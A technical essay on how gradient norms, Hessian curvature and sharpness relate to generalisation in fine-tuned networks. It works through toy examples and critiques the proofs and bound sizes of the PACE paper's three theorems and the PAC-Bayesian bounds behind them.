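# Smaller weight gradients and generalisation in fine-tuned neural networks: the argument, the experiments and the theorems

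## Gradients, curvature and the generalisation gap

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Each step is based on the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight. Generalisation is how well the network does on examples outside its training set, and it can be poor even when the training loss is very low.

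One explanation of good generalisation, dating back to the 1990s, is that the network's final weights sit in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. *PACE* (Ni, Zhang and Koniusz, 2024) applied this idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network, and stated a theorem that connects smaller gradients with better generalisation. Judging this claim requires knowing which gradient is meant, because "gradient norm" has at least four meanings in this literature, and one of these norms can be zero while another is large.

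### Training loss, population loss and the gap

Suppose there are n training examples, each an input x with a correct answer y, and that they come independently from one source. Write ℓ(w, zᵢ) for the loss of a network with weights w on example zᵢ. The training loss is the average over the examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, zᵢ)

The generalisation gap is the population loss, which is the expected loss on a new example from the same source as the training data, minus the training loss. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*.

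Researchers cannot compute the population loss because they don't have access to the full data distribution, so they estimate it on a held-out test set. Many then call test error minus training error "the" generalisation gap. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) objects that this usage can hide noise in the test set, repeated use of the same test data, and differences between the training and test distributions.

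Users care about the population loss, which is the training loss plus the generalisation gap, so a small gap alone does not make a network good. An untrained network that guesses at random, for example, has a gap close to zero because it does about equally badly on training examples and new ones. The population loss equals the gap only at interpolation, where the network fits every training example exactly and the training loss is zero.

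### Fine-tuning on little data

Fine-tuning usually uses a much smaller dataset than pre-training. The simplest method updates every weight, but for GPT-3 that means a separate copy of 175 billion weights for each task, which *LoRA* (2021) called prohibitive. Adapter methods freeze the pre-trained weights and train a few new ones. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) put small new layers into a frozen network and started them close to the identity function, so that at first they changed almost nothing. *Adapters* (2023), which presents a software library, uses the term more broadly for a family of methods that train only a small set of weights, including LoRA.

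LoRA (low-rank adaptation) works on one weight matrix at a time. If the frozen matrix W₀ has k rows and d columns, LoRA adds the product of a k-by-r matrix B and an r-by-d matrix A, with r small, and the layer computes W₀x + BAx. With k and d both 1,000 and r = 8, LoRA trains 16,000 weights alongside a million frozen ones. On GPT-3, it reduced the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. In the usual recipe, which *BaLoRA* (2026) sets out, A starts at small random values and B at zero, so BA is zero when training begins. Adding BA to W₀ after training gives a model that takes no more computation to run than the original.

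The generalisation gap matters more when the dataset is small. For weights fixed in advance, the training loss would differ from the population loss by roughly the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by √n, which is about 3 per cent of that standard deviation with 1,000 examples and 0.1 per cent with a million. Training widens the gap because it picks the weights for their low loss on these particular examples. Ni and colleagues ran their main comparison on 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each, and ran others with as little as one image per class.

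Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, show the effect in a language model. They fine-tuned a mathematics model on synthetic word problems whose difficulty they controlled. When the training problems were very hard and too few, the model got worse at every level of test difficulty, although the training loss had converged, and more data helped. They distinguish this from another failure, in which a model trained on easy problems improves on easy tests and gets worse on hard ones. In that case the test problems come from a different source than the training problems, so the generalisation gap as defined above doesn't cover it.

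### Four meanings of "gradient norm"

"Gradient norm" most often means the length of the loss gradient at the end of training, written ‖∇L(w)‖, where L is the average loss over all n examples. This is the weight gradient norm in the strict sense, and it appears in the main theorem of *PACE*.

Other papers use the gradients of single examples, which can be large even when their average is zero. Suppose a model outputs the same number w for every input, and two examples have correct answers 1 and −1. At w = 0, under the loss ½(w − y)², their gradients are −1 and +1, which average to zero although the model has fitted neither example. The equation for the generalisation gap in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Yang and Chaudhari, 2025) requires single-example gradients because their spread around the average increases the gap. That spread equals the mean squared length of the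 single-example gradients minus the squared length of the average gradient, which is 1 − 0 = 1 in this example.

The output gradient is the vector of derivatives of the network's output f(w, x) with respect to the weights. It does not involve the loss or the correct answer y.

Finally, some theorems add up squared gradients over the whole run. The main term in the bound of Chen and colleagues is

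(2/n) · √(L(start) − L(end)) · √(Σᵢ ∫ ‖∇ℓ(w(t), zᵢ)‖² dt)

where the integral runs over training time. A run can end with every loss gradient at zero and still have a large total, so the final weights alone don't determine this quantity.

The different meanings of "gradient" are easy to confuse in *PACE*, which uses ∇ for the gradient of the training loss in its first theorem and for the gradient of the output in its first proposition and second theorem. Its plots show the sum of the gradient norms of the layers, which need not equal the norm of the full gradient. For example, if two layers have gradients of norm 3 and 4, the sum is 7, but the norm of the full gradient is 5.

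With adapters, the size of the gradient also depends on which weights are counted. Let G be the loss gradient with respect to the full matrix W₀ + BA. The gradient with respect to A is BᵀG, and the gradient with respect to B is GAᵀ. Since B starts at zero, the gradient for A is exactly zero at the first step, however large G is.

### From the output gradient to the loss gradient

The chain rule links these quantities. Consider a network with a single output and the squared loss. Write rᵢ = f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ for the error on example i and gᵢ for the output gradient there. The training loss is (1/2n) Σ rᵢ², and differentiating it gives

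∇L(w) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ gᵢ

The loss gradient is an average of the output gradients gᵢ, weighted by the errors rᵢ. At interpolation every rᵢ is zero, so the single-example gradients rᵢgᵢ and the loss gradient all vanish, however large the output gradients are. For other losses, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output replaces rᵢ.

Anything that makes the errors smaller tends to make the loss gradient smaller, so a comparison of gradient norms between two models may only show which of them fits its training data better. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) guards against this by comparing fine-tuned networks at the same training loss, 6 × 10⁻⁴. For given errors rᵢ, small output gradients gᵢ guarantee a small loss gradient, since ‖∇L‖ is at most (1/n) Σ |rᵢ|‖gᵢ‖. But a small loss gradient doesn't imply small output gradients, because small errors alone can produce it.

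In a model with two weights, the loss gradient can fall to zero while the output gradient barely shrinks. Let f(x) = a·b·x, with one training example x = 1, y = 1, so that the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The output gradient at x = 1 is (b, a). At (a, b) = (1.1, 1), the output is 1.1 and the error is 0.1. The output gradient is (1, 1.1), and the loss gradient is a tenth of that, (0.1, 0.11), with length about 0.149. At (1, 1), the error and the loss gradient are both zero, but the output gradient is (1, 1), with squared length 2, only slightly less than the 2.21 at the first point.

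### Curvature and the Hessian

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, with one row and one column per weight. It describes the curvature of the loss, while the gradient describes its slope. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the greatest curvature. The sum of the eigenvalues is the total curvature. It equals the sum of the diagonal entries and is called the trace.

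Differentiating the squared loss a second time gives

H = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σ rᵢ ∇²f(w, xᵢ)

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. At interpolation the errors are zero and only the first sum survives. The diagonal entries of gᵢgᵢᵀ are the squares of the entries of gᵢ, so they add up to ‖gᵢ‖², and

trace of H = (1/n) Σ ‖gᵢ‖²

For squared loss at a perfect fit, total curvature is the mean squared length of the output gradient. Flatness there therefore depends on the output gradient and not on the loss gradient, which is zero. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) starts from the same form of the Hessian to compare small networks that fit their data exactly.

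In the two-weight model, the Hessian has b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 in the other two places. At (1, 1) all four entries are 1, so the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the trace is 2, equal to the squared length of the output gradient. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which a rises as b falls and the product stays near 1. Moving further that way, by multiplying a and dividing b by the same factor, changes the trace but not the function. At (1.1, 1) the trace is 2.21 and the eigenvalues are about 2.31 and −0.10. The trace still equals the squared length of the output gradient, but only because this model is linear in each weight separately, so the error-weighted sum adds nothing to the diagonal. This need not hold in larger networks.

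Negative eigenvalues like this one are common in trained networks because training stops short of a perfect fit. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks with 4,611 weights on a memory task until the loss fell below 5 × 10⁻⁵. In the four networks they checked, the loss gradient still had a length between 0.002 and 0.01, and the Hessian had several hundred negative eigenvalues.

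The identity also depends on the squared loss. Most classifiers and language models train on cross-entropy, which penalises the network for giving the correct answer a low probability. With cross-entropy, each gᵢgᵢᵀ is multiplied by the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. With two classes and probability p on the correct one, the slope of the loss with respect to the output has size 1 − p and the second derivative is p(1 − p). At p = 0.99 these are 0.01 and 0.0099. The loss gradient and the curvature therefore shrink together as the network grows more confident, even if the output gradient does not shrink. Scaling up the outputs of a cross-entropy network can be enough to make it look flatter and flatter.

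### Sharpness in two forms

The Hessian describes an infinitely small neighbourhood. Sharpness measures what happens at a definite distance, the perturbation radius ρ, and Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, define it in two ways. Without the scaling by weight size that they add, worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in training loss that any move of length at most ρ can produce:

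max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

Average sharpness is the expected rise in loss when every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ. The same ρ represents different distances in average and worst-case sharpness. Adding noise of size ρ to each of a million weights moves the network a total distance of about 1,000ρ.

For small ρ, average sharpness is about ½ρ² times the trace of the Hessian, even away from a minimum, because upward and downward slopes cancel in the average. *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) uses the trace divided by the number of weights as its measure of flatness. Worst-case sharpness for small ρ is about ½ρ² times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at a minimum. Away from a minimum the first-order term dominates, and worst-case sharpness is about ρ‖∇L‖, which connects the weight gradient norm to flatness. Sharpness-aware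 minimisation, a training method that lowers the loss at a nearby worse point, is designed to reduce this quantity.

With ρ = 0.1, the two points of the small model compare as follows.

| Quantity | (1.1, 1) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.005 | 0 |
| Length of the loss gradient | 0.149 | 0 |
| Squared length of the output gradient | 2.21 | 2 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 2.21 | 2 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2.31 | 2 |
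| Worst-case sharpness | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| Average sharpness | 0.011 | 0.010 |

Worst-case sharpness is two and a half times as high at (1.1, 1), where the slope accounts for more than half of its value of 0.027. Average sharpness differs by only a tenth. So worst-case sharpness, measured on a network that hasn't quite finished training, partly reflects how far the training is from converging. The slope and curvature terms are equal at ρ = 2‖∇L‖ divided by the largest eigenvalue, about 0.13 at this point, and the slope term is larger at smaller radii.

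Even a very small gradient left after training can matter. Huang and colleagues moved their trained networks 300 small steps, choosing the direction in which the loss rose fastest among those that were flat according to the Hessian. The training loss grew roughly tenfold, and at each step the gradient contributed a hundred to a thousand times as much as the curvature to the change in loss.

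## The argument that small gradients shrink the gap

The original argument that flat regions help compares the training loss and the population loss as surfaces over the same weights, and doesn't involve gradient norms. The two surfaces have similar shapes, because the training loss is an estimate of the population loss, but their lowest points are in slightly different places. Training ends near the lowest point of the training loss, so it slightly misses the lowest point of the population loss. The miss raises the population loss only a little in a wide valley but can raise it a lot in a narrow one.

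### Shifted minima

According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness in 1997 as the size of the connected region around a minimum where the training loss stays roughly the same. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) renewed interest in the idea by reporting that networks trained on large batches ended in sharper minima and generalised worse.

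Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, plotted the training loss and test error of a 164-layer image classifier in a plane through three points of its training run. The two surfaces had similar shapes but didn't line up. Ordinary training stopped near the edge of the low region. Averaging the weights from several points of the run gave a more central network, with a slightly higher training loss and a considerably lower test error.

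Saha (2026), in *ZENITH*, turns the picture into a formula. Let w* be the weights at the minimum of the training loss, and suppose that the test loss at w* equals the training loss at a shifted point w* + Δ. A second-order expansion gives

L(w* + Δ) ≈ L(w*) + ∇L(w*)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the gap is about ½ΔᵀHΔ, which is at most half the largest eigenvalue of H times ‖Δ‖². A shift of 0.1 gives a gap of about 0.01 along a direction with curvature 2, and about 1 along a direction with curvature 200.

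The shift Δ comes from the data, and its size also depends on the curvature, but this argument treats it as imposed from outside. Take a single weight, and let the population loss have its minimum at w₀ with curvature h. The training loss usually has a nonzero slope at w₀, because it is a noisy average over n examples. The variance of that slope is c/n, where c is the variance of the single-example gradients. To cancel a slope g, the weight has to move about g/h, so the squared shift averages c/(h²n). The shift raises the population loss by ½h times that, or c/(2hn). The training loss at its own minimum is also lower than at w₀ by the same amount, which brings the gap to c/(hn).

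Curvature is now in the denominator, so a flatter loss gives a larger gap if c stays the same. This happens because the training minimum varies more from one training set to another. The formula is exact for the model from the previous section that outputs the same number w for every input, under the loss ½(w − y)². There h is 1, c is the variance of the answers y, and the average gap is that variance divided by n.

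*Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) explains that with many weights the gap becomes Tr(CH⁻¹)/n, where C is the matrix of average products of single-example gradients. It also shows that if the network's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, and its errors are unrelated to the derivatives of its output, then C equals H. Without weight decay, the gap is then the number of weights divided by n, whatever the curvature. Weight decay, which penalises large weights with strength λ, makes a direction with curvature h count as h/(h + λ) of a weight, which is nearly 1 for sharp directions and nearly 0 for very flat ones. Flatness then shrinks the gap, but only by lowering this count.

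The formula requires a unique minimum and some curvature in every direction, and large networks usually have neither. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 5,000 networks to test how much this matters. Estimates of Tr(H⁻¹C) correlated well with the gap when the networks were close to the regime where they are almost linear in their weights during training, but the correlation disappeared outside that regime.

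Estimating the gap from gradients is also difficult because C has to come from the whole population. Overfitting makes the training gradients small, and at interpolation the training data would give an estimate of C = 0 and a gap of zero. Shoham and colleagues conclude that nobody can estimate the gap from training data alone once the network has overfitted.

The argument is also less reliable when data is scarce, as it usually is in fine-tuning, because a smaller n means a larger shift and a less accurate quadratic expansion. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) lists two other arguments for flatness: a flat minimum takes fewer digits to write down, and it leaves a wider margin between classes. The paper still considers it plausible that flat minima don't generalise well in low-data settings.

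### Theorem 1 of PACE

Ni and colleagues take a different route to flatness. They start from a theorem that Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) published in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. For a perturbation radius ρ, with high probability over the choice of training set,

population loss at w ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + R

Here ε is any change to the weights no longer than ρ, and R is a term that grows with the size of the weights and shrinks with n. The maximum is the training loss plus the worst-case sharpness. Foret and colleagues prove this bound with a PAC-Bayesian argument, assuming that adding random noise to the weights doesn't lower the population loss.

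From here Ni and colleagues need three moves. They take the worst ε to be the one that points along the gradient, ε = ρ∇L/‖∇L‖. They expand the training loss to second order at that point, which turns the right-hand side into

L(w) + ρ‖∇L‖ + (ρ²/2) · (∇LᵀH∇L)/‖∇L‖² + R

And since the fraction ∇LᵀH∇L/‖∇L‖² can't exceed the largest eigenvalue of H, written λ, they arrive at Theorem 1:

population loss at w ≤ L(w) + ρ‖∇L‖ + (ρ²/2)λ + R

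Proponents of this argument recommend collecting more data, keeping the weights and curvature small, and above all reducing the weight gradient norm. They add that reducing the gradient too far can hurt the network's ability to fit the data and raise both training and test loss.

The proof makes a mistake when it chooses ε along the gradient. The loss rises fastest in that direction at the current weights, but over a longer move another direction can raise it more. Suppose that near the current weights the loss is 0.3 + 0.01u + 50v², where u and v are the distances moved in two directions. The gradient points along u. With ρ = 0.1, moving along u raises the loss by 0.001, while moving along v raises it by 0.5. Replacing the maximum with the value along the gradient therefore makes the right-hand side smaller, so the upper bound no longer follows. If the gradient is exactly zero, it has no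 direction, and this choice of ε is undefined.

Foret and colleagues use the same gradient direction as a first-order approximation inside a training algorithm, where a rough answer is good enough, but the approximation still changes which minima are favoured. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that, for small ρ, minimising the loss in the worst direction favours minima whose largest curvature is small, while minimising it in the gradient direction favours minima whose smallest non-zero curvature is small. Minima of the second kind can be very sharp in other directions.

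In the toy loss above, the final step of the proof happens to restore what the substitution removed. The largest eigenvalue is 100, so (ρ²/2)λ is 0.5, and the whole expression covers the true worst case despite the weakness in the proof.

The remaining problem is the expansion. Ni and colleagues cut it off after the second-order term, say that they have put the higher-order terms into R, and state in the appendix that they assume the approximation preserves the inequality. It doesn't always do so. In the two-weight model of the previous section, at (1.1, 1) with ρ = 0.1, the gradient term of 0.0149 and the curvature term of 0.0115 add up to 0.0264, but the true worst-case rise is 0.0272. R can't account for the difference, because it is an explicit function of the size of the weights, their number and n, and it shrinks as n or ρ grows. The leftover terms depend on the shape of the loss, don't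 shrink with n, and grow with ρ.

### Repairing the proof

A standard argument fixes both problems by treating every possible move at once instead of picking one. Suppose that the Hessian changes by at most M times the distance moved, anywhere within ρ of w. Then every move ε of length at most ρ satisfies

L(w + ε) ≤ L(w) + ∇Lᵀε + ½εᵀHε + (M/6)‖ε‖³

Now bound each term separately. The product ∇Lᵀε is at most ‖∇L‖ times the length of ε, so at most ρ‖∇L‖. The term ½εᵀHε is at most (ρ²/2)λ⁺, where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. The last term is at most Mρ³/6. Since this covers every ε, it also covers the worst one, and

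population loss at w ≤ L(w) + ρ‖∇L‖ + (ρ²/2)λ⁺ + Mρ³/6 + R

with R exactly as Foret and colleagues define it. In the two-weight model M is about 4.8 at this radius, so the new term adds 0.0008 and restores the inequality.

The repaired version depends on M, which nobody knows for a large network and may be huge. Networks built from ReLU units generally have no such M, because these units output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero. But where M exists, the repaired version is a valid theorem and keeps the form that Ni and colleagues wanted.

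### How large R is

The advice to reduce gradients depends on the gradient term being a noticeable part of the bound, and that depends on R. With k weights and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, Ni and colleagues give R as the square root of

[k · log(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(log n / k))²) + 4 log(n/δ) + 8 log(6n + 3k)] / (n − 1)

For an illustrative adapter with 200,000 trainable weights, 1,000 training examples, ‖w‖²/ρ² = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the first term is about 9.22. Multiplying it by k = 200,000 gives about 1,844,000, and the other two terms add only 40 and 107. Dividing the sum by 999 and taking the square root gives R ≈ 43.

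The theorem is for losses between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, so a guarantee that the loss is below 43 is vacuous because it holds for any network. R falls roughly as 1/√n, so with everything else unchanged it takes about 1.85 million examples to bring R below 1, where the bound only begins to be informative. Foret and colleagues note in their proof that the inequality is trivial whenever ‖w‖² exceeds ρ²(exp(4n/k) − 1). In this example, that threshold is about 0.02ρ² and ‖w‖² is 10,000ρ².

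Counting only 200,000 weights also favours the argument, because the theorem in *PACE* covers all of the network's weights, including the frozen ones. For a network with 100 million weights and the same ratio, R would be about 960.

None of this makes Theorem 1 false. But if the weights in the example have length 10, so that ρ is 0.1, and the gradient has length 1, then the gradient term is only 0.1. Halving the gradient lowers the bound from about 43.1 to about 43.05, plus whatever the curvature contributes.

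Could a better choice of ρ rescue it? A larger radius lowers R, but only through a logarithm, while the gradient term grows in proportion to ρ and the curvature term in proportion to ρ². For the same adapter:

| Radius ρ | R | Gradient term, relative to the first row | Curvature term, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖/100 | 43.0 | 1 | 1 |
| ‖w‖/50 | 39.6 | 2 | 4 |
| ‖w‖/10 | 30.4 | 10 | 100 |
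| ‖w‖ | 11.8 | 100 | 10,000 |

In the last row the moves are as long as the weight vector, enough to erase the adapter, and R is still about 12. It drops below 1 only when ρ is more than fifteen times the length of the weights. The expansion in gradients and curvatures describes only a small neighbourhood, so it is useless at such distances. To be useful, the bound requires a ρ small enough for the gradient and curvature to describe the loss but large enough to make R acceptably small, and with 1,000 examples no radius meets both conditions. The theorem also assumes a radius fixed in advance, so picking the best ρ after seeing the data would need a further correction.

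### Smaller bounds and smaller gaps

Suppose that R were small. There would still be a step missing between "the gradient term is smaller" and "the network generalises better".

When a network fits its training data perfectly (interpolation), the term ρ‖∇L‖ is zero. Two such networks have the same gradient term even if one does well on new examples and the other has memorised noise, so any difference in their bounds must come from the curvature, the remainder or R. This is the normal situation for a large network fine-tuned on 1,000 examples until it fits nearly all of them, and it is where an explanation of overfitting is most needed. The gradient term matters for networks that stop short of a perfect fit.

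The bound is also only an upper limit. If one network's loss is at most 10 and another's is at most 12, the second may still have the lower loss. Showing that larger gradients mean larger gaps would require a matching lower bound, which Theorem 1 doesn't provide. No such bound can hold in general for the raw gradient norm. In the two-weight model, (1.1, 1) and (2.2, 0.5) compute the same function because the product of the weights is 1.1 in both cases. They therefore have the same gap, but their loss gradients have lengths 0.149 and 0.226.

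Bounds and gaps can even move in opposite directions. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes this for uniform-convergence bounds, which hold for every network in a region of weight space at once and therefore grow with the region. With more training data, networks trained on different samples spread over a wider region. Wider minima are supposed to go with better generalisation, but the extra width makes the bound larger.

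Theorem 1 bounds the population loss, so the bound includes the training loss as well as the gradient term. A method that lowers the gradient term by 0.1 but raises the training loss by 0.2 makes the bound worse. Ni and colleagues make essentially the same point when they warn against reducing gradients too far.

### Theorem 2: noise on the adapter

Theorem 1 motivates the training method that Ni and colleagues propose. They first tried keeping the fine-tuned network's outputs close to those of the pre-trained one, but this sometimes made the gradients explode. Instead, they use what they call consistency regularisation: they run each example through the network twice, with different random noise on the adapter, and penalise the difference between the two outputs.

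Write w₀ for the pre-trained weights and Δw for the change that the adapter makes, so that the fine-tuned weights are w₀ + Δw. The noise multiplies each entry of Δw by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Theorem 2 approximates the average squared difference between the two outputs, for one example and a network with a single output f, as

2σ² Σⱼ Δwⱼ² gⱼ² + σ⁴ Σⱼₖ Δwⱼ² Δwₖ² Fⱼₖ²

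where gⱼ is the output gradient for weight j and F is the matrix of second derivatives of the output (not of the loss, so not the Hessian H).

The noise moves weight j by a random amount with variance σ²Δwⱼ², so the difference between two independent moves has variance 2σ²Δwⱼ². To first order, each difference changes the output by gⱼ times its size, and because the contributions are independent, their mean squares add to give the first sum. The second sum comes from applying the same reasoning to the curvature of f. It is incomplete because Ni and colleagues stop the expansion of f at second order and so drop the product of the first-order and third-order terms, which is also of size σ⁴. The σ² part is therefore right for small noise, but the σ⁴ part is right only if the third derivatives of the output are negligible. The restriction to small noise matters because they tried values of σ from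 0.1 to 1.5 on one set of pet photographs. At σ = 1 the noise is as large as the adapter weights, and the approximation relies on those weights being small.

The penalty therefore lowers each output slope multiplied by how far the adapter has moved that weight. In the two-weight model, suppose the pre-trained weights are (1, 1) and the adapter has moved the first weight by 0.1. The output gradient at (1.1, 1) is (1, 1.1), and the penalty is 2σ² × 0.1² × 1² = 0.02σ². The second weight has the steeper slope but contributes nothing, because the adapter has not moved it.

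Reducing the slopes or shrinking the adapter lowers the consistency loss. When Δw is zero, as at the start of ordinary LoRA training, the loss is zero however steep the output is. The method is therefore a gradient penalty weighted by Δw.

The implemented method also departs from the theorem in how it adds noise. Separate noise for every weight and every example would take a lot of computation, so Ni and colleagues add noise to the adapter's output features, which amounts to using one random number for each row of the adapter matrix. To first order, the penalty then becomes 2σ² times the sum over rows of (Σⱼ Δwⱼgⱼ)², where j runs over the entries in the row. Products with opposite signs within a row cancel, so a row with large slopes and large adapter weights can add nothing to the penalty, as long as the noise leaves the output unchanged.

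### Theorem 3: drift from the pre-trained outputs

The other goal was to keep what the network learned in pre-training. Ni and colleagues measure the drift as the squared difference between the fine-tuned and the pre-trained outputs. For small Δw it is approximately [Σⱼ Δwⱼgⱼ − ½ΔwᵀFΔw]². Theorem 3 bounds this expression by

2d Σⱼ Δwⱼ² gⱼ² + d² Σⱼₖ Δwⱼ² Δwₖ² Fⱼₖ²

where d is the number of weights. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of a sum of d numbers is at most d times the sum of their squares. The same two sums appear in Theorem 2, so a small consistency loss limits the drift. In the two-weight example the drift is 0.01 and the bound is 2 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.04.

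The bound is tight enough when d = 2, but for realistic values of d the factors d and d² dominate it. For LoRA, d counts the entries of the full matrix BA rather than the trained weights, so a single 1,000-by-1,000 layer has d = 1,000,000. If σ = 1 and the consistency loss is 0.01, Theorem 3 bounds the drift by 10,000 when the loss comes entirely from the slopes, and by 10 billion when it comes entirely from the curvature of the output.

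The worst case occurs when all d products have the same sign and size. If their signs are mixed, their sum is far smaller and the drift can be close to the consistency loss itself. This probably explains why the method keeps the outputs closer in practice, as Ni and colleagues measured, although their theorem is much too weak to predict it. The row-wise noise reduces the factor d on the slope part to the number of rows, because its first-order penalty already contains the sum over each row.

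### Joining the three theorems

Theorem 1 is about the loss gradient, and Theorems 2 and 3 are about the output gradient. For the squared loss, ∇L is the average of rᵢgᵢ, the error on each example times the whole output gradient there. Multiplying each entry by the corresponding entry of Δw, which the symbol ⊙ denotes, and taking lengths gives

‖Δw ⊙ ∇L‖ ≤ (1/n) Σ |rᵢ| · ‖Δw ⊙ gᵢ‖

The consistency loss limits the lengths of the weighted output gradients on the right-hand side, so for errors of a given size it also limits the weighted loss gradient. It doesn't limit the plain ‖∇L‖ in Theorem 1, because the loss can be steep along weights that the adapter has barely moved. The penalty also competes with fitting the data, so a network trained with it may end with larger errors. If the weighted output gradients halve and the errors triple, the right-hand side increases by half.

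The argument works better through the curvature of the loss. When a network fits its training data exactly under the squared loss, H is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, so its largest eigenvalue λ is at most the average of ‖gᵢ‖². Smaller output gradients therefore lower an upper bound on the curvature term (ρ²/2)λ, while the loss gradient is zero and contributes nothing. The sounder reading of Ni and colleagues' argument for such a network is that their method may flatten the loss by making the output less sensitive to the weights. This still requires small gradients for all the weights in the bound, but their penalty acts only on the weights that the adapter has changed.

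## PAC-Bayesian theorems with gradient or curvature terms

*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) divides most generalisation bounds that involve flatness into two families. Minima-stability bounds use the fact that gradient descent with large steps can only settle in flat minima. PAC-Bayesian bounds guarantee the performance of a network with random noise in its weights, and curvature matters because the noise raises the loss less in a flat region. The theorem that Ni and colleagues took from Foret and colleagues is PAC-Bayesian.

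### Prior, posterior and the distance between them

A PAC-Bayesian bound uses two probability distributions over the weights. The prior P must be chosen before anyone sees the training data, but the posterior Q can depend on the data in any way. For neural networks, Q is usually a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, so drawing from Q means adding independent noise of standard deviation σ to each trained weight. The distance between the two distributions is the KL divergence, KL(Q, P), which is the average over draws from Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's.

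The proof rests on an inequality that holds for any function φ of the weights:

average of φ under Q ≤ KL(Q, P) + log(average of e^φ under P)

Let φ be t·n times the generalisation gap, where t is a positive number fixed in advance. Weights drawn from P don't depend on the training data, so their gap is an average of n independent errors and is rarely large. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average of e^φ over possible training sets is at most e^(t²n/8). With probability 1 − δ, the average under P is then at most 1/δ times that. Dividing by tn gives

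average gap under Q ≤ (KL(Q, P) + log(1/δ))/(tn) + t/8

Foret and colleagues use a version without t, in which the right-hand side is the square root of (KL(Q, P) + log(n/δ))/(2(n − 1)).

If P and Q are Gaussians with the same σ, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Suppose that distance is 1, with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. With σ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 50 and the bound on the gap is 0.17. With σ = 0.01, it is 5,000 and the bound is 1.58, which is vacuous.

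More noise makes the bound on the gap smaller, but it also raises the training loss of the noisy network by about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, fine-tuned an image classifier on six datasets with ordinary gradient descent and measured traces from 3,629 to 28,607. At the lowest trace, σ = 0.01 adds about 0.18 to the loss, and σ = 0.1 would add about 18 if the approximation still held. In a flatter region, the same noise raises the loss less, so σ can be larger and the KL divergence smaller. Flatness isn't sufficient, because the KL divergence also depends on the distance between the centres. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) concludes from earlier work that flatness must be combined with another measure, such as the size of the weights.

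### How the number of weights enters

With σ and the distance d between the centres fixed, the KL divergence doesn't depend on the number of weights k. If the total length of the noise, about σ√k, is fixed at ρ instead, then σ = ρ/√k and the KL divergence becomes kd²/(2ρ²).

A prior wider than the posterior does better. The best choice gives the prior a variance of σ² + d²/k, and the KL divergence is then

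½k · log(1 + d²/(kσ²)) = ½k · log(1 + d²/ρ²)

This is still proportional to k when d/ρ is fixed, and it is why R came to about 43 for an adapter with 200,000 weights. Li and Zhang (2021) note in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* that the number of parameters is a poor measure of a neural network's capacity, yet that number dominates this bound.

### From average noise to the worst case

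Foret and colleagues bound the population loss at w by the highest training loss within distance ρ, plus R. They centre the prior at zero, so d is the length of the weights. The best prior width then depends on the trained weights, which isn't allowed, so they fix a list of widths before training, with variances c·e^((1−j)/k) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, where c is a constant. They apply the bound to each width with failure probability 6δ/(π²j²). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and after training they can use the width closest to the best one. Using a list adds only a logarithmic term to R.

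At this stage the result compares the noisy network's average population loss with its average training loss. The next step bounds the average training loss using the maximum training loss within a distance ρ of the original weights. The squared length of the noise is close to kσ², and with probability at least 1 − 1/√n it is at most kσ²(1 + √(log n/k))². The proof sets ρ² equal to this upper limit. Noise no longer than ρ can't raise the training loss above the maximum, and longer noise adds at most 1/√n to the average because the loss never exceeds 1.

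Replacing the average rise in training loss with the worst-case rise can make the bound much weaker. For small noise, the average rise is about ½ρ² times the average eigenvalue of the Hessian, while the worst-case rise at a minimum is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. With 200,000 weights, a trace of 2,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 100, the average rise is about 0.005ρ² and the worst-case rise is about 50ρ², which is 10,000 times larger.

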